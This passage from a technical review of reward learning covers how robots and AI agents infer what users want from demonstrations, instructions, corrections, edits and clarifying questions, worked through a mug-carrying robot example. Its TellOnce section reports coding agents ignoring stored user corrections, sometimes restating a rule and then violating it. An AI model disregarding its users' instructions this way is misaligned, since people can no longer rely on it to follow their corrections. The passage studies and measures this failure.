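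The filter is a guess about people in general, made before the robot has asked this user anything. It will probably keep the laptop and exclude an apple. It may also exclude a plain-looking bowl that this user inherited and would hate to see broken, and then the robot will never ask about it. The method is therefore weakest for users with unusual wishes, who are also the most likely to find a standard reward misspecified.

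For the features that remain, the robot tells the user which ones it is unsure about, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". It then requests another demonstration with that feature in mind. Merker and colleagues call this prompt a causal intervention because it changes what the user attends to. If the distance still varies after the user has thought about it, the robot has good reason to conclude that they don't mind.

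However, a user who doesn't care about the vase may steer round it only because the robot mentioned it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters, and collect demonstrations only if it does. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, also uses explanations, but to verify and improve a learned reward.

### Why the new demonstrations need different weights

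Someone who concentrates on the vase may now neglect the laptop. Suppose the user with weights (-1, -3, -3) first showed path D, which passes the vase, because they had forgotten about it. When the robot asks about the vase, they show path C, which avoids the vase but passes the laptop. If the agent uses β = 1 and assumes the user paid full attention both times, it finds the two demonstrations about 16 times more probable under the path-length proxy than under the user's real weights, and the extra demonstration has made it more confident in the wrong reward.

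Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying avoids this by assuming different attention levels for the two sets of demonstrations. The flagged features get low attention and the others get high attention in the original set, and the reverse holds in the new set. The agent then looks for one set of reward weights that explains all the demonstrations under these assumptions.

In the example, the agent now assumes that the user ignored the vase when they showed D and paid attention only to the vase when they showed C. With attention levels of 0 and 1, the pair of demonstrations is about 2.4 times more probable under the user's real weights than under the proxy. Merker and colleagues tune the levels on separate simulated feedback instead of setting them to exactly 0 and 1.

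The correction depends on flagging the right feature. If the user showed D because they didn't mind the vase, lowering the estimate of their attention to the vase in that demonstration discards good evidence. The new demonstrations then have to supply that evidence again.

### The simulation

Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot arm carrying a coffee cup. The intended reward had four features: distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and how upright the cup was. A simulated user gave 10 initial demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the features, then up to 5 more while attending only to the features the robot asked about. The experimenters repeated each test with 5 random seeds. They scored the learned reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest.

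Whichever single feature the user had neglected, asking about the flagged feature gave better results than asking about random ones. The method did nearly as well as a version that was always given the neglected feature. With two neglected features, it still beat random questions, though the size of the gain depended on the pair. When the experimenters added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions, it did at least as well as random questions in every case.

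A neglected feature doesn't always need attention. When the user ignored height above the table, the robot scored well even before it asked anything, because trajectories that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low. The variance test can flag gaps in the teaching that have little effect on behaviour.

The simulated users closely matched the method's assumptions, since they attended to each feature reliably or not at all, and the reference distributions came from demonstrators of the same kind. The simulation therefore shows that the detector works on the kind of inattention it was built for. Real people's attention may drift during a single movement, which the model doesn't allow for.

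### Twelve people and a real arm

In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions, in which it only requested a demonstration, first carried out the movement its current reward favoured, or explained which feature it was uncertain about. The neglected feature was distance from a person in one task and distance from the laptop in the other, and participants gave three demonstrations for each.

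Merker and colleagues added each participant's demonstrations to the same fixed initial set, learned a new reward and measured how much it had improved.

| What participants received | Mean change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| A request only | -0.018 |
| A view of the robot's planned movement | -0.016 |
| An explanation naming the feature | +0.021 |

The difference between the explanation and each alternative was statistically significant but small. A change of 0.021 is about 2% of the range between the best and worst available trajectories. In the other two conditions, the extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse on average, even though participants were trying to help.

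Much of the benefit came from the separate attention levels. The agent used them only in the explanation condition, because that was the only condition in which the robot had told participants what to concentrate on. When Merker and colleagues analysed the same explained demonstrations with equal attention to every feature, the change was -0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they applied the separate levels to all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant.

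The study therefore supports the claim that an explanation makes demonstrations easier to interpret, because it gives the agent a reason to assume what the person was paying attention to. It doesn't establish the broader claim that an explanation alone leads people to give better demonstrations. To help separate the two effects, the study could have included an intermediate analysis in which the agent trusted the initial demonstrations less on the neglected feature but treated the new ones as ordinary demonstrations. Lowering that trust is reasonable whatever the robot says next.

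The explanation changed how participants gave demonstrations. Out of 24 tasks in each condition, they reported emphasising only the neglected feature 12 times after an explanation, once after watching the robot and never after a request alone. Their demonstrations also varied more on the features that the robot hadn't mentioned, as the method assumes.

But the demonstrations also varied more on the feature that the robot *had* mentioned. In the task about the person, the standard deviation of participants' average values rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with an explanation. Some participants took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than they would have otherwise. Others kept as far away as possible. On average, the distances barely changed. These differences are between people, while the detector measures variation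 within one person's demonstrations, so they don't directly contradict the variance test. But they do show that naming a feature doesn't make clear what the user should demonstrate about it.

The explanation didn't make the work feel significantly easier. Five participants liked it best, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred a bare request. Some found it easier to correct a movement they had just seen.

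The study also didn't test this section's main question. The experimenters told everyone at the start to keep the mug upright, low, and away from electronics and people, and reminded them before each condition, so nobody had a chance to be indifferent to the laptop. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study didn't test the detector either. These choices make sense for an experiment about explanations, but a home robot would have to find the neglected feature itself and then learn from someone who might not care about it.

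### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

Asking for another demonstration gives more work to someone who has already struggled to show what they want. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) therefore has the robot show two trajectories and ask which is better. Before asking, the robot edits its beliefs. It keeps what the demonstrations implied about well-taught features, erases what they implied about neglected ones, and moves the weights of irrelevant ones towards zero. In simulation, this gave 13.0% more reward after five questions than ordinary preference learning that started from unedited beliefs.

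In the simulation, when the detector wrongly flagged a feature that the user had taught well, the agent erased a correct belief. It then performed worse than an agent with the right list until the user's answers replaced the lost information.

Directing people's attention to one feature has another drawback. If the user compares trajectories only by their distance from the vase, the answers show whether the vase matters but not how long a detour the user would accept to stay away from it. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with directed attention peaked after a few questions and then declined as the weight on that feature grew relative to the others. One participant in the accompanying user study said they weren't sure how much to prioritise the named feature.

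In that study, also with 12 people, the edited beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward. Participants found explained questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. This is useful because the most informative questions for a robot can seem arbitrary and misleading to people, as Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) note in *Here's What I've Learned*. But the experimenters again told participants the objectives and gave the agent the correct list of neglected features, and a simulated user had provided the initial demonstrations. The second study therefore doesn't fill the gap left by the first.

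### A feature that never varied

A feature can also have low variance because the user never had a chance to change it. If the training room contained no vase, the mug's closeness to the vase was zero in every demonstration. The variance test would probably count this as a sign that the user paid careful attention to the feature, and classify it as well taught. The robot would then have no reason to ask about a vase when it later encountered one.

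The same can happen when the vase is present. Ten demonstrations of path B in scene 1 all have the features (2, 0, 0), so every variance is zero. The robot would find nothing to ask about, although the demonstrations leave "laptop", "vase" and "both" equally likely. The test is designed to detect features that the user neglected, so it misses features whose effects can't be told apart in that room.

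Merker and colleagues say that poor teaching can result from features that stay constant, but their experiments don't test this case. They drew the start and end of each movement at random, so the distances varied.

A better test would build the reference distributions from the same scenes as the demonstrations. If attentive and inattentive users would both produce zero variance in those scenes, the agent should conclude that it has learned nothing about the user's attention. Somebody would then have to change the room to find out, as in scene 2.

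For *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations for each feature the robot didn't know. Some concerned only that feature, some only a known feature, and some both. The team also varied where the movements started and ended. They already knew which features they wanted to separate, but an ordinary user may not realise that two objects have always stood together.

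### The glass mug

Sometimes nobody notices that a feature never varied in the demonstrations until the robot fails. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) starts from such a failure. In its example, a robot learned in a factory to fetch ceramic and metal mugs. Its new owner, who has a glass mug, asks for "my mug", and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The owner sees the crash but can't tell whether the cause was the glass, the table or where the mug was standing.

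The owner demonstrates fetching the glass mug once. The demonstration shows the right movements, but not whether the glass should matter. This owner may want the robot to handle all mugs alike. Another might consider the glass object a cup and not want the robot to fetch it when they ask for a mug.

To find out, the robot searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made its old policy behave like the owner. It edits its picture of the scene one visual property at a time, for example by turning the mug blue, removing the table or replacing glass with ceramic. It then runs the old policy on each edited picture. Formally, it minimises the number of changed properties, subject to

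|action in the edited scene − action in the user's demonstration| < ε

at every step, where ε is a small tolerance. If the policy succeeds once the mug is ceramic, the glass was probably the problem. The robot shows the owner its failed attempt alongside this imagined success, called a counterfactual demonstration, and asks whether the mug's material should matter.

If the owner says the material doesn't matter, the robot copies their demonstration many times, changing the material in each copy, and trains on all of them, so it learns to ignore the material from one demonstration. If the owner says the material does matter, the robot doesn't make the copies. The answer distinguishes between two goals that fit the demonstration equally well, although the method changes the robot's policy directly, without using an explicit reward.

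Peng and colleagues tested this in three simulated domains. In the first, an agent moved to a coloured goal. In the second, it had to collect a key and unlock a door on the way to the goal. In the third, a robot arm put one object on another, with 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours.

In a pilot, five people tried to list the properties relevant to the arm's task without seeing any counterfactuals. None did better than chance. Two listed too much, to be safe. The other three left things out because they took the current scene for granted. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, for example, they named the colour of the goal but not its shape, because it didn't occur to them that the goal could be anything other than a pan. Paying closer attention to the scene might not have prevented these omissions.

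The main experiment had 20 participants and 240 responses. In all three domains, people identified the cause of a failure significantly more accurately with counterfactual demonstrations than from the robot's behaviour alone. The difference was largest for the arm, which had the most properties to choose from. When Peng and colleagues retrained the robot with the accuracy rates people had achieved, more accurate answers led to more efficient learning.

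The experiment also tested whether people could tell when a change mattered. Sometimes the goal was specific, such as going to the blue object, so a counterfactual with a red object didn't fit what the user wanted. Participants correctly rejected such counterfactuals 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, their answers would have taught the robot to ignore something that mattered.

This comes closer to testing indifference than Merker and colleagues' studies do, because the right answer was sometimes "it matters" and sometimes "it doesn't". But the experimenters assigned the goals, so participants applied a stated wish instead of working out their own. An ideal demonstrator also supplied the demonstrations, whereas in practice the user would have to supply them.

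The search needs a list of properties that might matter and a way to edit them realistically. Peng and colleagues tried every option in turn, which could take too long in a cluttered home. If the real cause isn't on the list, the robot may find no counterfactual to show. The method also starts only after a failure, so it can't reveal that glass was missing from the training until the robot has crashed.

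Editing the laptop or the vase wouldn't help the mug robot in scene 1. Its old policy chooses paths by length alone, so it would take path A instead of the user's path B however the objects looked, and even if somebody removed them. The policy that failed on the glass mug could fetch other mugs, whereas the mug robot correctly follows a reward that omits the laptop.

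## Can the user's words settle what behaviour leaves open?

Suppose the mug robot's user carries the mug along path B in scene 1 and says "stay away". The detour shows only that something was wrong with path A. The words explain the detour but don't name the object to avoid. Someone who only wanted short paths would be unlikely to say "stay away", so the agent can drop the proxy, which still had a probability of 0.09 after the demonstration. But path B keeps away from both objects, so "laptop", "vase" and "both" each end up with a probability of one third.

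The same words are more useful in scene 2. If the user says "stay away" while carrying the mug along path D, right past the vase, they are unlikely to mean the vase. After both demonstrations, with the proxy gone, the posterior is 0.70 for "laptop", 0.27 for "both" and 0.03 for "vase".

A complete sentence such as "Stay away from the laptop" rules out "vase", which no number of demonstrations in scene 1 could do. It doesn't rule out "both", because a user who minds both objects may mention only the one that worries them at the time. If such a user would name the laptop alone one time in four, and a user with the "laptop" weights would always do so, the agent should give "laptop" a probability of 0.8 and "both" 0.2. The agent also still doesn't know how long a detour the user would accept.

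### Turning an instruction into a mask

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions to limit what a learned reward can depend on. In the paper, a robot arm carries a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each moment: 12 for the position and orientation of the gripper, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. A neural network converts these numbers and the user's instruction into a reward. With few demonstrations, the network can learn accidental patterns. For example, if people curve the arm around the laptop, the network may learn to reward curved movements.

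To prevent this, a language model (GPT-4o) reads the instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant. The resulting list of ones and zeros is the mask. For "stay away from the laptop", a good mask keeps only the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

The simplest way to use a mask is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. Hwang and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training loss:

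L = L_IRL + λ · Σ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

L_IRL is the usual loss, which falls as the demonstrations become more probable under the Boltzmann model. The instruction is ℓ, and mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is s with number j changed by a random amount. The sum runs over all the demonstrated states and all 19 numbers, so the loss grows whenever changing an irrelevant number alters the reward. The strength of the penalty is λ.

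The language model's mistakes are easier to correct with the penalty than with zeroing. If the mask wrongly excludes the laptop's position, setting that number to zero prevents the reward from depending on it, whatever the demonstrations show. With the penalty, training can still make the reward depend on the laptop's position if that explains the demonstrations well enough.

In simulation, each artificial user gave each of five features, including distance from the laptop and the tilt of the mug, a weight of 1, -1 or 0. That allows 242 preferences, not counting indifference to all five. Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on 40 of them, fine-tuned on 30 others and measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two new trajectories. Masked IRL outperformed earlier language-conditioned methods by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times less data. Setting inputs to zero also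 worked well when the masks were perfect, but did poorly with the language model's masks, especially with many demonstrations.

In a test on a real robot arm, two experts guided the arm by hand to record 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences. Each learned reward was then used to choose the best of a set of recorded trajectories. With the language model's masks, the average loss of true reward was 44.8% lower than for a model that received the instruction without a mask, and with perfect masks it was 59.4% lower. The experts knew the robot and were following a stated preference, so ordinary users may give less consistent demonstrations.

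### Completing "stay away"

The method needs an extra step when the instruction is vague. A second language model, GPT-5, receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. It looks for a complete command that would explain how the demonstration differs from the shortest path. If the user said "stay away" and their path is further from the table than the shortest one, the command becomes "stay away from the table". If several commands fit, GPT-5 is prompted to return all of them.

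In scene 1, the user's path B is further from both the laptop and the vase than the shortest path, A, so the model should return two commands. Both are harmless as training examples, because the network learns a separate reward for each instruction and path B obeys both. But this still leaves open which command the user meant.

Scene 2 has two shortest paths, C and D. If the user demonstrates D, comparing it with C suggests that the laptop explains the user's choice, but comparing it with D itself leaves no difference to explain. It might be better to compare the demonstration with the path the robot was about to take, since the user was reacting to that path.

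Hwang and colleagues tested this step in simulation with six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some instructions left out the object ("stay close") and others left out the relation ("table"). The language model's answers included the right command 76.4% of the time. It returned an average of 1.12 commands per instruction, so it didn't reach that rate by listing every possibility.

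The clarified instructions also led to better masks. Of the numbers marked relevant, 71% actually were, up from 53% with the vague instructions, compared with 79% for instructions that were clear from the start. The share of relevant numbers that were marked fell slightly, from 91% to 88%. On preferences absent from training, Masked IRL with clarified instructions picked the better trajectory 21.4% more often than the unmasked model with vague ones.

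The test was easier than the mug example because only one feature mattered at a time, so no simulated user cared about two objects at once. Hwang and colleagues also ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate set of answers. A robot with a real user couldn't pick out that set without already having the right answers.

### What people usually mean

A language model completes "stay away" based on what people typically mean by it, which may not be what this user means. In one worked example in Hwang and colleagues' prompt, a user says "stay away" and carries the mug high above the table and over the laptop. The given answer is "stay away from the table", on the grounds that a laptop is flat, so keeping away from it means keeping to one side. That is probably right for most people, but it would be wrong every time for someone who lifts the mug over the laptop to avoid knocking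 the screen.

A wrong guess by the language model is most dangerous where behaviour is least informative. Suppose a user cares only about the vase, but the model rates "stay away" as nine times as likely to refer to the laptop, because coffee damages electronics. Further demonstrations of path B in scene 1 leave these odds unchanged, so only the guess about typical users separates the two objects. If the guess is used as a prior, demonstrations in other scenes can still overturn it. For example, if the user carries the mug along path C in scene 2, the odds shift towards the vase by a factor of 20, giving "vase" a probability of 0.69 and "laptop" 0.31. This correction would be impossible if a mask had deleted the vase.

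Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the masks can make the reward less reliable. They suggest asking people to help refine the masks and estimating how uncertain each mask is, but they haven't tested either idea.

### How far does a correction reach?

People also correct software agents in words, but the scope of these corrections is often unclear. Suppose a programmer says "don't do that" after a coding agent leaves temporary files behind. The agent can tell what "that" refers to, but not whether the correction covers this file, this project or every task from now on. All three interpretations forbid what the agent has just done, so the agent is in the same position as the robot in scene 1. Hearing the correction again would separate "this project" from "every task" only if it came in a different project.

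*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that turns corrections into lasting rules. It records the behaviour the user asked for, where the rule applies and any exceptions, using the user's words as evidence. It doesn't store instructions that concern only the current task. If the meaning or scope remains unclear, the rule stays inactive. Later feedback can revise or replace a rule, and the user's current instructions take precedence over anything the system has learned.

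Leaving an unclear rule inactive seems a sensible default. An agent that applies a correction too narrowly makes the user repeat it, which is annoying but visible, whereas one that applies it too broadly may change work in another project without the user noticing. The case for this default is weaker when repeating the mistake would do serious harm, for example by deleting a file that somebody needed.

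Before building the system, Zhou and colleagues tested whether agents follow corrections they already have. They collected 142 cases from one person's conversations with coding agents over about two months, each pairing a correction with behaviour that violated it. They used these cases to build 19 test tasks with 29 checks, then gave six models different versions of the user's past corrections.

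| What the agent received | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by a memory system | 42.5% |
| Written rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the written rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with a stated scope and checks on the agent's behaviour | 70.1% |

The agents violated almost half of the preferences even when they were given every rule. Sometimes an agent repeated a rule in its plan and then failed to follow it. Clearer wording wouldn't necessarily fix that, because the agent already had the rule.

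The last row adds both a scope and a check, so this comparison can't show which of them helped. In a later experiment, selecting only the relevant rules reduced violations by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. Adding the checks and making the agent revise its work reduced them by a further 15 to 16 points on a benchmark called ClawArena, but by at most 2.7 points on a set of travel-planning tasks. Most of the improvement on ClawArena therefore seems to come from making the agent follow its rules rather than from working out when they apply.

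The main tests used three simulated users, who corrected the agents during learning tasks and then stayed silent during new ones. TellOnce had the lowest violation rate with all three models on both benchmarks, and the agents' task scores stayed about the same. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ClawArena, violations occurred in 39.2% of rounds, compared with 81.5% for the best competing system. That is a large improvement, but a user would still see violations often.

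### Complaints that don't contain a request

A correction can also leave out what the user wants instead. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 corrective or clarifying messages from real conversations with coding agents. In 135 of them, the user pointed out a problem without stating the desired result.

LiveAsset, a proposed system, reads each corrective message together with the agent's work before and after the correction. The earlier version helps identify the user's complaint, and the revision is evidence of what might satisfy them. In one example, an agent writes a script for a review of a hair styler and includes the claim "I save 10 min." The user objects because they have never timed it. LiveAsset stores the requirement that personal claims must match the user's experience, along with the reason for it and the fact that the user hasn't timed the styler. When the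 timing is unknown, the agent should leave a placeholder for the user to fill in.

Each requirement has a condition that determines when it applies. For a request q and the agent's work y, the goal is

applies(q, y) = 1 ⟹ met(q, y) = 1

The requirement about personal claims applies only when a script contains one. Before the agent delivers its answer, LiveAsset uses the stored reason to check which requirements apply, and sends the answer back for revision if any of those are unmet. This handles scope more flexibly than attaching a rule to a project, because whether a request triggers a requirement can depend on what the agent produces.

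The agent wrote the revision, so a change in it shows only what the agent thought the user wanted. The user's acceptance is better evidence, but if the revision changed two things at once, the acceptance doesn't show which change mattered. For example, if the user accepts an email that the agent made both shorter and more formal, the user may have cared about only one of those changes. The same ambiguity arises when a robot avoids the laptop and the vase together.

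Liu and colleagues had simulated users correct agents over several turns, then gave the agents the original requests again without the corrections. The tasks were research reports, shopping and travel recommendations, and orders or bookings. With GPT-6 Luna, LiveAsset met 90% to 95% of the requirements the users had revealed, while TellOnce met 73% to 88%. Some of this difference may be due to the test, which repeated the same tasks, because TellOnce discards instructions it classifies as specific to a single task. In a separate analysis of how the systems select stored lessons, TellOnce had stored nothing from three of the conversations for this reason.

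Removing the agent's replies, tool results and files from the learning data lowered the share of requirements met by 2.3 to 8.8 percentage points. This supports the idea that corrections are easier to interpret alongside the work they refer to. Removing the stored reasons lowered the share by 3.4 to 13.7 points.

Performance on different but related tasks was less consistent. On one benchmark, an agent using DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 0.866 with LiveAsset and 0.957 when it received the earlier conversations in full. Summarising a correction can discard the detail that shows when it applies. All the users were simulated and judged the work against fixed criteria, so these tests don't show how well the system would handle someone who complains inconsistently or changes their mind.

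### Three ways to read an edit

Users of writing assistants often correct a draft by editing it. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that an edit contains several kinds of feedback. The assistant can treat the edited text as a demonstration to imitate, treat the edit as a preference for the new text over the old, or treat the amount of editing as a cost to reduce.

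These interpretations differ when the user fixes only some of the faults. Suppose someone wants a short, formal email but has time to correct only the greeting of a long draft. An agent that treats the result as a demonstration will learn to write emails that are too long. If it treats the edit as a preference, it learns only that the new version is better than the old. If it judges the draft by how much the user changed, it will underestimate how far the draft was from what the user wanted.

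Misra and colleagues assume that people are more likely to edit a worse text into a better one than the reverse:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user changes draft y into y′ in context x, and π\* gives the probability that an ideal assistant would write each text. They prove that, under this assumption, preferences taken from edits follow the Bradley-Terry model. This justifies the usual preference-learning method, even though one text in each pair comes from the user rather than the agent.

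They also assume that the user has a probability of at least γ of producing the ideal text in a single edit. Even with unlimited data, copying the edits can leave up to a fraction 1 − γ of the original gap between the agent and the ideal assistant. That is a tenth of the gap when γ is 0.9 and nine tenths when γ is 0.1. Learning from preferences avoids this limit but needs data that cover the relevant kinds of text well. Learning from costs also needs good coverage, and works best when the cost function is simple.

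Misra and colleagues tested the first two approaches with simulated users who had hidden style preferences for summaries and emails. Thorough users applied all their preferences when editing the training data, while partial users applied a random selection. The test user was always thorough. The table shows how much editing the agent's texts then needed on average, so lower is better.

| Method | Summaries, thorough users | Summaries, partial users | Emails, thorough users | Emails, partial users |
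|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Learn preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Train on both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Copying users' edits to summaries worked fairly well when the users were thorough and hardly at all when they weren't, as the theory predicts. For thorough users, learning preferences produced worse summaries than no training did. Using both kinds of feedback was safer, though not always best.

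An edit still doesn't show why the user made it. A deleted paragraph may have been wrong, too long or unsuitable for that reader. The experiment included a version of this problem, because the simulated users' preferences depended on the type of article, which the agent wasn't told. The methods learn what to write without recovering a reason, so anyone checking what the agent had concluded would have little to inspect.

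### Which questions are worth asking?

An agent can ask what a user meant instead of guessing. The mug robot could request a new demonstration or ask, "Do you mind the laptop, the vase or both?" The answer would be useful only if it might change what the robot does.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question a, given the conversation so far h, as

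V(a | h) = E[max E[U(y) | h, a, o]] − max E[U(y) | h]

U(y) is how good outcome y is for the user, and o is their answer. The agent chooses the outcome with the highest expected value, once with the answer and once without it. The outer average is taken over the answers the user might give.

Suppose the robot has ruled out the proxy and gives each rival a probability of one third. In scene 1, asking gains nothing, because path B is best whatever the user says. In scene 2, the best path without asking is E, which scores -2 under every rival. If the user answers truthfully, the robot can take D for "laptop" or C for "vase", each scoring -1, or E for "both", scoring -2. The average is about -1.33, so asking gains two thirds of a point, minus the burden of interrupting the user.

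A language model can't calculate this exactly for an open-ended request, so Pranav M R and colleagues train one to ask good questions. They start with a detailed description of a photograph, hide 1 to 15 details and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The model questions a simulated user who has the full description, then writes its own description. Its reward is the share of hidden details it recovers.

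When the simulated user answered one question per hidden detail, training raised recovery from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so the improvement came from asking rather than from better guessing. These low figures also show that a model's general expectations recover little when someone has a particular image in mind.

When the model could decide how many questions to ask, it tended to stop too early, and recovery was 7.2 to 13.3 points lower. Training with impatient simulated users didn't make it better at questioning impatient users.

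A preregistered study with 76 people gave more modest but still encouraging results. Participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked. On average, they answered 2.81 questions with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The trained assistant's questions were longer, so participants read and wrote more in total. The final descriptions still came closer to the reference, improving on the participant's first request by 0.035 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.018 for the untrained assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues didn't measure whether people were more satisfied with their images, and it is hard to tell how noticeable a difference of this size would be.

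When a model doesn't know what the user wants and doesn't ask, influences unrelated to the user can sway its choices. Pranav M R and colleagues describe an earlier shopping experiment in which many models became highly susceptible to nudges when products had matching prices and ratings. Giving the models an explicit profile of the user suppressed the effect.

### Preferences that form during the conversation

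Participants in the image study could look at the photograph whenever they needed an answer, but many users have nothing like that to consult. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that people often form preferences while talking to an agent, so a question can fail because the user has no answer yet. For example, someone buying their first hiking boots may be unable to say what lug depth (the depth of the sole's tread) they prefer because they have never heard of it.

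The COPREF model of the user uses a distinction from economics between three types of feature. Users can answer a question about a "search" feature, such as price, without help. For an "experience" feature, they need to see examples before they know what they like. For a "credence" feature, such as the difference between two fabrics, they need an explanation first. A feature's type can vary from person to person.

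Saracay and colleagues checked this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Every participant wanted examples or an explanation before answering about at least one of ten features. They went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The study had no comparison in which people simply heard the question again, and it counted any written preference as a success. It shows that people often want help before answering, but it is weaker evidence that the help gave them a preference they would keep.

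COSHOP is a benchmark built on this model, with simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. Each shopper's target is the last item that a real person bought or rated highly. At first, the shopper is aware of only a few of the preferences that would identify the target. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences it has developed by then.

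Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when given the full list of preferences at the start, but through conversation the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models exceeded 56% for any type of product. Newer models are now available and may do better.

Part of the problem was that the models struggled with ordinary questioning. When shoppers could answer any question about their preferences, GPT-5.2's accuracy was only 57.0%. It fell to 27.7% when some features also needed examples or explanations. About a fifth of its questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly. Every model gave a median of zero technical explanations, even though the instructions included a summary of the theory. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the models' descriptions of example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy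 rose from 36% to 46%, so showing people more about their options seems to help.

The scores may understate what the agents achieved, because another language model had to identify the features each message mentioned. It identified the features in questions correctly only 74% of the time. But the simulated shoppers were easier to work with than real people. One suitable example or explanation was enough to give them a preference, and they never forgot it or changed their minds.

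The benchmark also doesn't fully test the claim that preferences form during conversation. Each shopper's target is fixed before the conversation begins, and the agent only helps them discover preferences that lead to it. A preference that forms during a conversation might have turned out differently if the agent had explained things differently. Suppose the mug robot's user has never thought about the vase. They may ask for a detour if the robot mentions that a knock could break the vase, but decide that the vase will be fine if the robot mentions instead that the detour doubles the length of every trip. Both statements can be true, and the user may have no earlier preference that makes either answer the right one.

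## What should the agent do while several goals remain possible?

The mug robot may have to set off before its user has explained what they want. Suppose its only evidence is that the user took path B in scene 1, and it must now carry a mug across scene 2. It gives "laptop", "vase" and "both" a probability of 0.30 each, and the proxy 0.09. The table shows each path's score under each candidate. Regret is again the reward lost, here compared with the best path under the same candidate.

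| Path | Proxy | Laptop | Vase | Both | Expected score | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, past the laptop | -1 | -4 | -1 | -2.5 | -2.36 | -4 | 3 |
| D, past the vase | -1 | -1 | -4 | -2.5 | -2.36 | -4 | 3 |
| E, round both | -2 | -2 | -2 | -2 | -2 | -2 | 1 |

### Choosing a path without asking

An agent that acts on the most likely reward must break a three-way tie here. If it picks "laptop", it takes path D and loses three points if the user minded the vase instead. This rule also ignores how far ahead the leading candidate is, so the agent takes D whether "laptop" has a probability of 0.31 or 0.99.

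An agent that maximises expected reward averages each path's reward over the whole posterior. Paths C and D average about -2.36 each, while E scores -2 whatever the user wants, so the agent takes E, the detour. E is the best path under only one of the four candidates, but it is never far from the best. D would have a higher average than E only if the probability of "laptop" rose above about 0.49, assuming the other candidates kept their proportions.

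The agent could also ignore the probabilities and guard against the worst case. The cautious planner in Lavaland did this by choosing E, the path with the highest worst-case score. E also has the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between a path's score and the best score under the same reward. Adding a constant to every path's score under one reward doesn't change these gaps, so regret has the advantage of not depending on where we set zero. In scene 1, the worst-case regret is 2 for path A and 1 for path B, so the robot takes B whichever path's score we set to zero.

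Regret and expected reward both depend on the scale of each candidate reward. If we double all the weights in the "vase" candidate, it counts for twice as much in both calculations. An agent that doesn't know β can't learn the scale from behaviour, so somebody has to choose it.

The rules select different paths once the user has carried the mug along path D. The posterior is then 0.62 for "laptop", 0.24 for "both", 0.11 for the proxy and 0.03 for "vase". Path D has an expected reward of -1.45, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it. The two worst-case rules still select E because D scores -4 under "vase", and they would select E however small the probability of "vase" became.

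One remedy for this excessive caution is to drop any candidate whose probability is below a cutoff, such as 5%. Without "vase", the worst regret is 0.5 for D and 1 for E, so the regret rule switches to D. The worst-score rule still selects E until "both" is dropped too, which takes four demonstrations of D. A user who had to show the same path four times might reasonably give up on the robot. The 5% cutoff is also arbitrary, and a designer would probably want a lower one for a robot that carried something more dangerous than coffee.

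### What a question is worth

Asking was worth two thirds of a point to a robot that had already ruled out the proxy. With the proxy still possible, a robot that learned the intended reward before moving would score -1 unless that reward was "both", so its expected score would be

0.70 × (-1) + 0.30 × (-2) = -1.30

Without asking, the robot can score at best -2. A question that settles which goal the user has is worth asking if the burden of answering it is less than about 0.70 points. One point is equivalent to one unit of extra path, so the robot should ask if answering would bother the user less than an extra 0.7 units of path.

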